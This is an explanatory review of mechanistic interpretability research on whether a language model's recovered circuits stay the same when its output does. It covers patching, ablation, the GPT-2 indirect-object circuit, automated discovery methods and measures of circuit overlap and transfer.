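# Same output, different circuits: does stable behaviour in a language model rest on stable internal mechanisms?

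## What is a circuit, and what would it mean for one to stay the same?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain these predictions by describing the computations inside the network. Their usual unit of explanation is the circuit, a sparse subgraph of the model's parts and connections that reproduces much of the model's performance on one task. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the idea from a 2020 research programme, which treated neural networks as compositions of interpretable features, to its use in language models.

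People who rely on a language model tend to check whether its answer stays the same when they reword a question. The answer may stay the same even when the circuits that researchers recover for the two wordings differ. Researchers nonetheless often write of "the" circuit for a task, as if each model had exactly one. How to interpret a difference between circuits depends on what a circuit consists of and how researchers find one. Researchers did most of the groundwork on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

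### The residual stream as a graph

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. Every layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. An MLP block (multilayer perceptron, a small conventional network) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither kind overwrites the vector; each adds its output to what is already there. The vector is therefore a running sum, and its name is the residual stream:

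$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_{h} \Delta_h(x_i) + \Delta_{\text{mlp}}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x_i$ is the stream as it enters layer $i$, $\Delta_h$ is what head $h$ adds to it, and $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ is the stream after all the heads in that layer have added to it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model assigns a higher probability to a token with a higher logit.

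Because the stream is a sum, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, can write the final state as the embedding of the input plus the contribution of every head and every MLP block. Whatever a component reads along the way is also a sum of this kind, so the model can be drawn as a graph. If a component $f$ reads $a + b$, the graph has an edge from $a$ to $f$ and another from $b$ to $f$. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, each head receives an edge from every component in earlier layers, each MLP block receives those and also edges from the heads of its own layer, and the output receives an edge from everything. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in total. The count is this high because it treats each head's three inputs separately: the query (what a position looks for), the key (what other positions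 offer for matching) and the value (what the head copies).

An edge in this sense is part of the researcher's description of the model, not a separate connection inside it. The running program adds the components' outputs into one vector and does not keep them separate. The graph lets a researcher ask what would happen if one component stopped receiving the output of another. It can be made finer, with a node for every neuron or every token position. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat choosing the level of detail as a separate step, to be completed before any search begins.

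### Patching and ablation

Researchers use activation patching to find out whether a component or an edge matters. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes it as three runs of the model. An example prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary".

1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the prompt and stores the output of every component.
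2. In the corrupted run, the researcher feeds in a near copy that lacks the information the task depends on, and again stores everything. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.
3. In the patched run, the clean prompt goes in again, but at one chosen place the researcher substitutes the stored value from the corrupted run. The model recomputes everything downstream.

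The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If it drops sharply, the answer depended on something the patched location carried. One can also start from the corrupted prompt and restore a single clean value to see whether that value is enough to bring the answer back. Patching a component changes its input to every later component that uses its output, whereas patching an edge changes its input to only one of them.

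Testing a whole circuit means patching everything outside it at once. In the notation of Hanna and colleagues, each component $v$ then reads

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} i_e\, z_u + (1 - i_e)\, z'_u$$

where $z_u$ is the output of component $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output in the corrupted run, and $i_e$ is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for all others. With every edge included this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt, and with none it is the ordinary model on the corrupted one. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output on the task. Hanna and colleagues compute it as $(m - b')/(b - b')$, with $m$ the circuit's score and $b$ and $b'$ the full model's scores on clean and corrupted prompts. A circuit at 1 matches the model, and a circuit at 0 does no better than the model does on corrupted input.

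Ablation is the general term for removing a component's contribution, and researchers disagree about what to put in its place. Zero ablation sets the value to zero. But the rest of the network may never have received a zero there during training, so performance could drop because the input is unusual and not because the component is missing. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference prompts, which preserves whatever is constant across those prompts and removes what varies. An average can be unusual too. In an example that Rai and colleagues pass on, a component's outputs lie on a circle, so their mean lies at the centre, where no real output falls. Resample ablation (also called interchange ablation) takes the value from one other prompt, as in the three runs above, so the substitute is at least a value the component produces.

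Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, favour setting everything outside the circuit to zero. They argue that averaged and resampled values keep traces of the original input, which can make a circuit look more faithful than it is. When they applied zeros to circuits from earlier studies, performance fell to near-random levels. A circuit that passes their test is called a standalone circuit or, in some papers, a sheaf. Conmy and colleagues tested their search method on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. The search did poorly with resampled values but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. However, zero may well be a natural "off" value in a compiled model without being one in a trained model. In both kinds of model, whether a subgraph counts as a circuit depends on how the rest of the model is silenced.

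### The hand-found circuit in GPT-2 small

The prompt about Mary and John is an example of indirect object identification, or IOI. Two names appear, one of them appears again as the giver, and the correct completion is the other name. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which was, to their knowledge, the largest attempt until then to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

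Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits by hand, patching at each stage to see which heads fed the ones already identified. They found 26 heads in seven classes, which together carry out a simple procedure: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Duplicate Token Heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and record that the name is repeated. Induction Heads, which depend on a class of Previous Token Heads, supply the same information by another route. At the end of the prompt, four S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, John) read this information and write it into the queries of the Name Mover Heads, which then attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. The other two classes fit the procedure less neatly. Negative Name Mover Heads make the correct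 answer less likely, and Backup Name Mover Heads copy the name if the regular ones are knocked out.

When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the attention heads outside the circuit, the 26 heads in it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. This figure covers only attention heads, because they left all the MLP blocks in place, and the model could not do the task when they knocked out all the MLP blocks after the first. They also applied a harder test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike when both lose the same heads. A search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, close to the original logit difference. Heads outside the circuit can evidently contribute substantially to the task.

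The description of the algorithm did better in one respect, because it led to a correct prediction about behaviour. If a prompt repeats both "Mary" and "John", discarding duplicates no longer singles out a name, so the model should make more mistakes. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23% of such prompts, compared with 0.4% when the prompt contained an additional "John" instead. It is less clear how far any of this extends to other models. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads directly affected the output, but some of these did not attend to the two names.

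### How automatic methods choose edges

Finding a circuit by hand is slow, and since 2023 several procedures have automated the search. They all take a task and a graph and return a subgraph, but they use different criteria to select its edges.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from Conmy and colleagues, works through a model's components from the output back to the input. At each component, it tests the incoming edges in turn by replacing each edge's value with its value on a corrupted prompt. If the replacement shifts the output distribution by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a year with a later one, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Its results depend on the threshold, the corrupted prompts and, in one case, the order in which it visited the edges.

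Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids running the model once per edge. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) estimate the effect of each patch by multiplying the change in the edge's value by the gradient, which measures how steeply the output score responds to small changes in that value. Two forward passes and one backward pass give a score for every edge, and the circuit is the $k$ edges with the highest scores. These scores are rough estimates, and on a task in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function, Syed and colleagues found that they correlated only weakly with the effects of real patching ($R^2 = 0.27$).

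Errors can arise when the gradient is near zero at the clean input but the full change to the corrupted value would have a large effect. EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients), a variant from Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several points on the line between the corrupted and clean inputs. They used five points in their experiments.

Other methods learn which edges to keep. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) freeze the model's weights and give each edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its clean and corrupted values. Training adjusts these numbers to preserve the model's output while keeping as few edges as possible. Rounding each number to 0 or 1 then fixes the circuit. The researchers applied the method to models as large as CodeLlama-13B, about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small.

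DiscoGP, from Yu and colleagues, learns such masks too, over individual weights as well as edges, and sets whatever it removes to zero. Its training objective also rewards a circuit if the model does no better than chance without it.

These procedures define a circuit differently. ACDC tests edges one at a time, with previously rejected edges already removed, and keeps those whose removal would change the output too much. EAP scores each edge as if all the others were intact, and DiscoGP searches for a subgraph that performs the task on its own. Two of them could therefore return different subgraphs for the same model and prompts, and each could be correct by its own definition.

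### Four levels of sameness

Mechanistic stability means that the internal computation behind an answer stays the same under some change to the prompt or the model. It needs a stated level of description, because two computations can match in one respect and not in another. Four levels recur in the research on circuits:

1. Edges: the two circuits contain the same connections.
2. Components: they contain the same heads and MLP blocks, whatever the connections between them.
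3. Signals: the components pass one another the same information, in a form that later components use in the same way.
4. Algorithm: the same steps lead from input to answer, whichever parts carry them out.

Two circuits with the same edges must also have the same components, but they can still carry different signals. Circuits with quite different components can also implement the same algorithm.

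In the IOI task, for example, swapping the first two names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is still "Mary", and the account that Wang and colleagues give, with its classes of heads and its procedure for discarding duplicates, still applies. (They derived the circuit from both orders pooled, so we don't know whether each order alone would have produced the same edges.) But the swap changes one of the two signals that S-Inhibition Heads send. It reverses the position signal, which marks where the repeated name first appeared, and leaves the token signal, which marks which name is repeated, unchanged.

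Wang and colleagues measured the difference with an interchange intervention, which replaces an internal state with the state from another input to test whether the output follows that input. They ran the model on the original prompts but replaced the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads with those heads' outputs on the reordered prompts. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favoured "John". The original and reordered runs gave the same answer by the same algorithm and through the same heads, but using the heads' reordered outputs in the original runs broke the behaviour.

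The two runs use the same signals if that means their components exchange the same variables, since only the value of the position signal differs, but not if it means the activations themselves are interchangeable. When only the prompt's opening is lengthened, the activations appear interchangeable too. Wang and colleagues replaced the S-Inhibition outputs with those from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between the two mentions of "John", and the logit difference hardly moved (3.57 against 3.56). The position signal seems to encode relative distance, so it stays the same when a preamble is added but changes when the names are reordered.

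The components and edges could also change while the signal and algorithm stay the same. This would happen if a rewording shifted the model's reliance from Duplicate Token Heads to Induction Heads, or vice versa, since both supply the position signal. Comparing edges would detect this change but could miss the earlier one entirely, especially since many automatic methods use a single node per head for the whole prompt and do not represent token positions.

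### Three questions about changing circuits

The claim that a model's circuit for a task "is not stable" can be an answer to any of three questions.

One question is whether a model contains more than one circuit, or subgraph, that can do the task on its own when the model and prompt are fixed. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-2 small has several such circuits for IOI, and that they overlap very little.

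Another question is whether a model uses different circuits for different prompts. To test this, the researcher keeps the model fixed and applies a prompt transformation, a change that should leave the correct answer recoverable in the same way, such as rewording, reformatting, swapping names or translating into another language. Bhaskar and colleagues made a similar comparison in CodeLlama-13B, on evaluating Boolean expressions. They extracted one circuit from prompts with instructions and another from prompts with worked examples. The sparser circuit shared 62.7% of its edges with the other, and each performed well on the other's prompts.

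We can also ask whether training changes the circuit while the model keeps giving the same answers. In this case the prompts stay fixed, and further pretraining or fine-tuning on new data changes the weights.

The other two questions are much harder to settle if the answer to the first is yes. When many subgraphs suffice for a task, a discovery method has to pick one, and its pick may depend on details unrelated to how the model computes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, describes how this can happen in a method like ACDC. When each of several edges is dispensable on its own, greedy pruning must keep some and drop others, and a small difference in the input can change which ones it keeps. The circuits for two prompts may then look different even though the model processes both prompts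 in the same way.

Circuit drift is the difference between the circuits that researchers recover before and after a prompt transformation or further training, when the output stays the same. The literature has no settled name for it. Papers use the terms circuit stability, rephrasing variance and prompt-specific circuits, and it is not always clear which of the three questions they address. Because the definition concerns recovered circuits, drift includes differences caused by the discovery method as well as changes in the model. Separating the two requires a repeat-extraction baseline, which is the overlap between the circuits that the same method finds in two runs under the same condition.

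## How is circuit drift measured?

Measuring circuit drift takes four steps:

1. Transform the prompts, for example by rewording them or swapping the names.
2. Confirm that the model's output has not changed.
3. Extract a circuit for each version of the prompts, using the same discovery method and settings.
4. Compare the circuits.

For the last step, some measures compare the circuits' components and others compare what the circuits do. A score on any of these measures is hard to interpret without a reference value.

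| Measure | What it compares | Reference value | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap | Shared edges, out of all edges in either circuit | Chance; repeat extraction | Edges that can stand in for one another |
| Directed containment | Share of one circuit's edges that the other also has | Share of the whole graph that the other circuit takes up | A large circuit contains almost anything |
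| Node overlap | Shared heads and MLP blocks | Chance; circuits for other tasks | New connections among the same components |
| Weighted overlap | Importance scores of all edges | Repeat extraction | Errors in the scores |
| Cross-condition transfer | A circuit's accuracy on the other condition's prompts | Accuracy on new prompts from its own condition | Different computations that work on both |
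| Accuracy with the circuit removed | What the rest of the model can do | Guessing | Other circuits that could do the task |
| Interchange accuracy | Whether the output follows a swapped-in state | Swaps within one condition | Different routes to the same state |
| Feature variance | A feature's activation across rewordings | Variance across repeats | Features that only register the new words |

### Did the output stay the same?

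The surest way to check that the output stays the same is to run the full model on both versions of each prompt and keep only the pairs with matching answers. Average accuracy is a weaker check, because a model that answers 93% of questions correctly in each of two wordings could still switch between right and wrong on up to 14% of them.

Several studies rely on averages anyway. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task, in which the model sees a string of random words, then the first five words again, and has to supply the sixth. They grouped the words into bands by how common they were in the training data. Models above 70 million parameters were right on at least 92.9% of prompts in every band. Each band has its own words, so individual prompts can't be matched across bands. Chen and colleagues also report averages, but the two IOI circuits discussed below both scored 100%, so the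 averages can't hide differences in which prompts each circuit got right.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. This is a prompt-by-prompt count, but it doesn't compare one wording with another. Circuit error averaged 0.15 when the prompts were paraphrased, so the circuits being compared already disagreed with the model on about one prompt in seven.

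In other studies the output clearly changed. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) appended a single word, such as "please", "banana" or an insult, to each question, and accuracy fell in most of the seven models tested. The internal changes they measured therefore aren't drift in the sense used here.

The check is even harder when the transformation changes the form of the answer. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) study models that grade texts. Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, then answered "No" when asked simply whether they were similar. Feldhus and colleagues treat this as an inconsistency, which seems reasonable, but it requires deciding which ratings count as a "yes".

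### Edge overlap and the chance level

Edge overlap, also called Jaccard similarity or intersection over union, is the most common way to compare two circuits $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. It runs from 0, when the circuits share no edges, to 1, when they are identical. Chen and colleagues report two circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2, and they found the second by penalising the reuse of edges from the first. One circuit has 1,158 edges, the other has 1,289, and they share 96. Together they contain 1,158 + 1,289 − 96 = 2,351 distinct edges, so the overlap is 96/2,351, or 4.1%.

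Two random sets of edges would also overlap a little. The circuits make up 3.56% and 3.97% of the graph, which puts the whole graph at about 32,500 edges, in line with the exact count of 32,491 for GPT-2 small. If someone drew both sets at random, each edge in $A$ would have a 1,289 in 32,491 chance of also being in $B$. The expected number of shared edges is

$$\frac{1{,}158 \times 1{,}289}{32{,}491} \approx 46$$

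The union would then have about 2,401 edges, for an overlap of 1.9%.

The two circuits share 96 edges, about twice the 46 expected by chance, and a random draw would rarely land more than about 13 edges from 46. They therefore overlap more than chance explains, even though the search was pushing them apart. Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% overlap as close to what chance would give, which is fair in absolute terms because both percentages are tiny.

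Random edges are also a weak baseline. A working circuit has to connect the input to the output, and many randomly chosen edges won't be part of a connected path between them. Two working circuits would therefore probably share more than 1.9% of their edges even if they had nothing else in common.

The chance level depends heavily on circuit size. For two circuits of $k$ edges each in a graph of $|E|$ edges, Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, gives it as

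$$\frac{k}{2|E| - k}$$

In GPT-2 small, the overlap expected by chance is 0.3% between two circuits of 200 edges, 0.8% between two of 500, and 18% between two of 10,000. An overlap of 4.1% would therefore be about 13 times chance for two 200-edge circuits but far below chance for two 10,000-edge circuits.

Circuit size also affects the overlap. If a circuit of 200 edges lies entirely inside one of 2,000, the overlap is only 10%. Overlap can therefore be low just because the discovery method stopped at different circuit sizes.

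Mahale shows that pooling circuits of different sizes can reverse the comparison between discovered and random circuits. He ran thousands of defensible analyses of GPT-2 small on IOI, with circuits from 10 to 10,000 edges, and turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers perform the computation and how widely the circuit spreads. Two analyses gave different statements 73% of the time, compared with 68% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the discovered circuits looked less stable than random ones. When he compared only circuits of equal size, the discovered circuits gave different statements 27% of the time and the random ones 42%. Random sets of 1,000 edges or more touch all 156 heads and MLP blocks, so they always produce the same statement, which made the pooled random circuits look stable.

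### Extracting the circuit twice

An overlap of 40% or 60% is hard to interpret without a repeat-extraction baseline, even when the chance level is known. To measure this baseline, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times in each frequency band, using new words and sequences each time, and compared the overlap within bands to the overlap between bands. The chance level in the table below is calculated from the average share of edges that ACDC kept.

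| Pythia model | Edges kept | Chance overlap | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 18.3% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| 160M | 12.3% | 6.6% | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| 410M | 4.4% | 2.2% | 44.6% | 43.0% |
| 1B | 9.1% | 4.8% | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| 1.4B | 2.8% | 1.4% | 38.5% | 36.6% |

In the last row, circuits for common and rare words share little more than a third of their edges, but two circuits for equally common words share only slightly more. Without this baseline, the low overlap would look like strong drift. About 2 percentage points of the difference are associated with word frequency, an effect that is statistically reliable but tiny compared with the variation between repeats.

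Dividing by the chance column also reverses the comparison between models. Raw overlap within a band falls by half from the smallest model to the largest, which suggests that circuits in larger models are less stable. Relative to chance, overlap rises from about 4 times to about 27 times. Neither measure is the correct one, since raw overlap counts how many edges recur, while the ratio gives the same recurrence more weight when the circuit is a small part of a large graph.

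The baseline also depends on whether the researcher changes only the random seed, resamples the same prompts, or generates new ones. Méloux and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.56 under bootstrap resampling (drawing a new dataset from the old one, with some prompts repeated and others left out), 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. The paraphrase figure therefore looks like moderate drift compared with a perfect score of 1, no drift compared with the new datasets, and unusual stability compared with the bootstrap. The comparison is rough because the figures are averages over GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter Llama models, and the paraphrase figure leaves out one of the three tasks.

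Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8 under bootstrap resampling before calling a circuit stable. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but small circuits fail it after far fewer edge changes than large ones. Replacing one edge in a six-edge circuit leaves five shared edges out of seven distinct ones, an overlap of 0.71. The IOI circuits they list for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct range from 3 to 12 edges.

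Feldhus and colleagues paraphrased the instructions to their grading models, traced the circuits again, and measured how much the new circuits overlapped the originals. They compared this overlap with the overlap between circuits traced on two halves of the same data, between circuits for different tasks, and between random sets of edges. The paraphrased circuits overlapped the originals about as much as the circuits from the two halves overlapped each other. Only renaming the prompt's field labels reduced the overlap noticeably. With these comparisons, a result can be placed on a scale from the overlap between circuits for different tasks to the overlap between the two halves, which is the most the method allows.

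### Containment, components and weights

Directed containment accounts for differences in circuit size. It divides the number of shared edges by the number of edges in one circuit, $|A \cap B|/|A|$, so its value depends on which circuit is the denominator. For the two IOI circuits, it is 8.3% in one direction and 7.4% in the other, compared with about 4% expected by chance in both.

Containment, the share of the smaller circuit's edges that also appear in the larger, is more useful when one circuit is nested in another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which proposes further training to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, reports both overlap and containment for IOI circuits from different seeds. The median overlap was 0.53, but 93% of the smaller circuit lay inside the larger. Those numbers fit a larger circuit with roughly 1.7 times as many edges as the smaller, so most of the apparent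 disagreement is about how many edges to include. But containment always favours large circuits, and the full model would score 100% against any circuit.

Node overlap applies the same formula as edge overlap to heads and MLP blocks. It can show that two circuits use the same parts with different connections, and it is usually higher than edge overlap. But it can be very high by chance. Random sets of 1,000 edges touch every component in GPT-2 small, so two random circuits as large as the pair in the IOI example would have a node overlap of 100%. Unrelated tasks can also share components. In Gemma-3-12B, Feldhus and colleagues found that the 200-edge circuits for any two of their grading tasks shared about half or more of their components. A node overlap of one half between two wordings of one task would therefore be weak evidence that the task's circuit had survived.

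Edge and node overlap both require a cut-off to decide what belongs to the circuit. With a method such as EAP, two edges with nearly identical scores can fall on opposite sides of it, and a trivial change in the prompts may then swap them. Overlap counts this swap as heavily as the loss of the most important edge. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own measure and suggest that weighting the edges might reveal a stable core with a changing periphery.

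A weighted comparison keeps the scores. If $a_e$ and $b_e$ are the sizes of the scores of edge $e$ in the two conditions, one option is

$$\frac{\sum_e \min(a_e, b_e)}{\sum_e \max(a_e, b_e)}$$

which reduces to ordinary edge overlap when every score is 0 or 1. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids the cut-off with "soft" circuits of a related kind. Weighted measures are only as good as the scores, which are often rough gradient-based estimates. With tens of thousands of edges, many small errors can also add up.

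Circuits can also be compared without matching individual edges. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes circuits of learned features in Gemma-2-2B and combines the features into a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to the model's activations to change its behaviour. Between two random draws of examples, edge overlap was 0.77 for a circuit related to toxic text and 0.58 for one related to sycophancy, with node overlaps of 0.86 and 0.62. The steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 respectively, where 1 means the same direction. The toxicity circuit was therefore the more stable of the two by edge overlap but the less stable by cosine similarity. Averaging many features smooths over changes in individual edges, which helps with steering but could also hide a real change in how the features connect.

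### Testing what the circuits do

Cross-condition transfer, unlike these measures, involves running the circuits. It tests a circuit found on one kind of prompt on another kind. With several conditions, the results form a matrix with a row for each circuit and a column for each set of test prompts. The diagonal shows each circuit's accuracy on its own condition. If the other entries are about as high, the circuits are interchangeable in terms of accuracy on these prompts, even if they share few edges.

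Bayat Makou and colleagues built such a matrix for four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. Transfer was generally high but depended on direction. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the rarer words scored 92.1% on prompts with common words, while circuits from common words scored 71.7% on prompts with rarer ones. They attribute the difference mainly to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. Transfer scores, like overlap scores, need a repeat baseline. The baseline here was reassuring, since circuits tested on new prompts from their own band stayed within 2% of their original accuracy.

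A one-way failure can therefore mean that one circuit is a smaller version of the other. Failure in both directions is stronger evidence of a real difference, because neither circuit explains the model's behaviour on the other's prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports failures in both directions between variants of IOI in all three models tested. Its most striking drop was on a task that asks about one of several entities in a prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the faithfulness of a circuit found on questions about the first entity fell from 0.93 to 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

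Transfer results also depend on which edges the researcher keeps active during evaluation. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges in the circuit. Source-level evaluation, which is common, keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, so information can travel along edges that the discovery method rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested only the edges that all five conditions shared, source-level accuracy was higher than edge-level accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in Pythia-1.4B. Source-level evaluation would give the same result for two circuits that differ only in the extra edges it keeps.

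Two circuits can have the same accuracy but get different prompts right. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, in models above 70 million parameters, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of prompts. Much of this agreement may be due to chance, since two circuits that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes will agree 82% of the time. A more informative result is that circuits from different bands agreed at least as often as circuits from the same band. Mahale corrects for chance with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two circuits agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Across his analyses it was 0.015. Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

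Another test removes the circuit and runs the rest of the model. Accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted, and to at most 0.44% for the other six. Chen and colleagues report 46.2% and 45.8% for their two IOI circuits, which is no better than guessing between two names. By this test each circuit is necessary. Yet each also does the task alone, without more than nine-tenths of the other's edges. A failure after removal shows that the remaining network doesn't work as it stands, and it is compatible with another working circuit inside that network. (The search also rewarded circuits whose removal broke the task, so this result is partly built in.)

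Interchange accuracy is measured by replacing a state inside the model with the corresponding state from another input. It is the share of these swaps after which the model gives the other input's answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different frequency bands. In the four larger models, interchange accuracy was at least 94%, and it was almost the same for swaps within a band. As a check, they made the swap at every layer, and in the first three layers it never transferred the answer.

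The choice of layer limits what a high score can show. After the last layer, a swap at that position has to succeed even if the two computations were quite different, because the state there already determines the answer. A low score is also ambiguous, because the same heads can carry out the same procedure with different signals, as the S-Inhibition Heads do for the two name orders in IOI.

### Measures on attribution graphs

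An attribution graph covers a single prompt, and its nodes are learned features instead of attention heads and MLP blocks. To build one, researchers replace the MLP blocks with transcoders, networks that imitate each block using features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then trace how the active features contribute to one another and to the output.

The simplest comparison is again overlap, here between sets of features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses five wordings per entity, all with the same answer. The sets of features overlapped significantly more than chance in all four subject areas tested, most strongly in the early layers. Because the wordings concern the same entity, some of this overlap may come from features that respond to shared words rather than from shared reasoning. The paper also compares how each feature behaves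 across wordings. For example, a feature's activation peaked at the same token 85–98% of the time.

Shimgekar and colleagues measure the variance of each feature's activation instead. For each question they trace a graph for every version of the prompt, normalise the activations within each graph, and compute

$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\tilde a_v^{(1)}, \ldots, \tilde a_v^{(K)}\big)$$

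where $\tilde a_v^{(k)}$ is the normalised activation of feature $v$ in version $k$. They call the quarter of features with the lowest variance "core" and the quarter with the highest variance "variant". This keeps information that overlap discards, since a feature can stay in the graph while its activation doubles or halves.

But the labels are relative. Some features will always be in the top quarter, even if every feature barely moves, so the existence of variant features is not evidence of drift. The transformation itself also adds variance. When the prompt gains the word "banana", a feature for "banana" becomes active, as it should. Normalising within each graph can spread this effect to other features, because a strong new feature can lower their normalised values even when their raw activations have not changed.

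The graphs also describe the model with transcoders in place, which only approximates the original. Shimgekar and colleagues found that this replacement model's accuracy stayed within 4.7 percentage points of the original's under every kind of prompt, with an average difference of 1.8 points. That is a useful check on the replacement's answers, but it does not establish that the replacement reaches them in the same way as the original.

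## Can one model do the same task through circuits that barely overlap?

Researchers first learned that a language model can have more than one way to do a task when they removed a component that seemed important and the model still gave the right answer.

### Redundancy after damage

Wang and colleagues found a well-known example in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). The circuit's Backup Name Mover Heads normally contribute little, but when researchers knock out the regular Name Mover Heads, the backup heads take over copying the correct name.

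McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed something similar in whole layers while studying how language models recall facts. When they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training and so encourages the network to develop backups.

McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP blocks lower the score of whichever token the model gives the highest probability. If an ablation has already lowered that token's score, these blocks may lower it less, which could explain some of the recovery without any component taking over the lost computation.

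A model can use redundant paths even when none of its components have been damaged. In *How to Think Step-by-Step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) reported that Llama-2 7B writes the answer through several parallel paths when it reasons in steps.

The IOI circuit shows that being able to do a job, doing it and being necessary for it are different things. The Name Mover Heads copy the name in an ordinary run, but the model can still do the task without them. The backup heads can also copy the name, but they normally do little of the copying. Testing only whether each group can copy names would not show which group normally does it.

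### Searching for a second circuit

Chen and colleagues looked for redundancy in undamaged models to test what they call the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, the assumption that a model performs each task through a unique or nearly unique mechanism. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called DiscoGP to prune both weights and edges. Chen and colleagues extend DiscoGP but prune only edges.

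The search gives each edge $e$ a learnable number $l_e$, which a sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns into a value between 0 and 1. Edges with high values tend to stay in the circuit. After finding one circuit, with edges $R$, the researchers search again with a penalty for reusing those edges:

$$O(R) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the whole graph. The search minimises this penalty together with three other terms:

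$$F + \lambda_s S + \lambda_c C + \lambda_o O(R)$$

The fidelity term $F$ is large when the circuit does the task badly, and the completeness term $C$ is large when the rest of the model can still do it. The sparsity term $S$ is the same sum as the overlap penalty, but over every edge in the graph. The search therefore penalizes an edge from the earlier circuit twice, once for making the circuit larger and once for being reused. It still keeps the edge if removing it would reduce accuracy enough to outweigh both penalties. The $\lambda$ values set how much each term counts.

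This method produced the two IOI circuits in GPT-2 small that share 4.1% of their edges and both score 100%. To score, a circuit only has to give the correct name a higher probability than the other name in the prompt. This criterion is quite loose, because the correct name does not have to be the circuit's most likely next word.

The two circuits look more alike in their nodes than in their edges. Each uses about 70% of the nodes in the graph, and their node overlap is 64.2%, compared with about 54% for random sets of the same sizes. They mostly connect the same nodes in different ways. The few edges they share are concentrated in the early layers.

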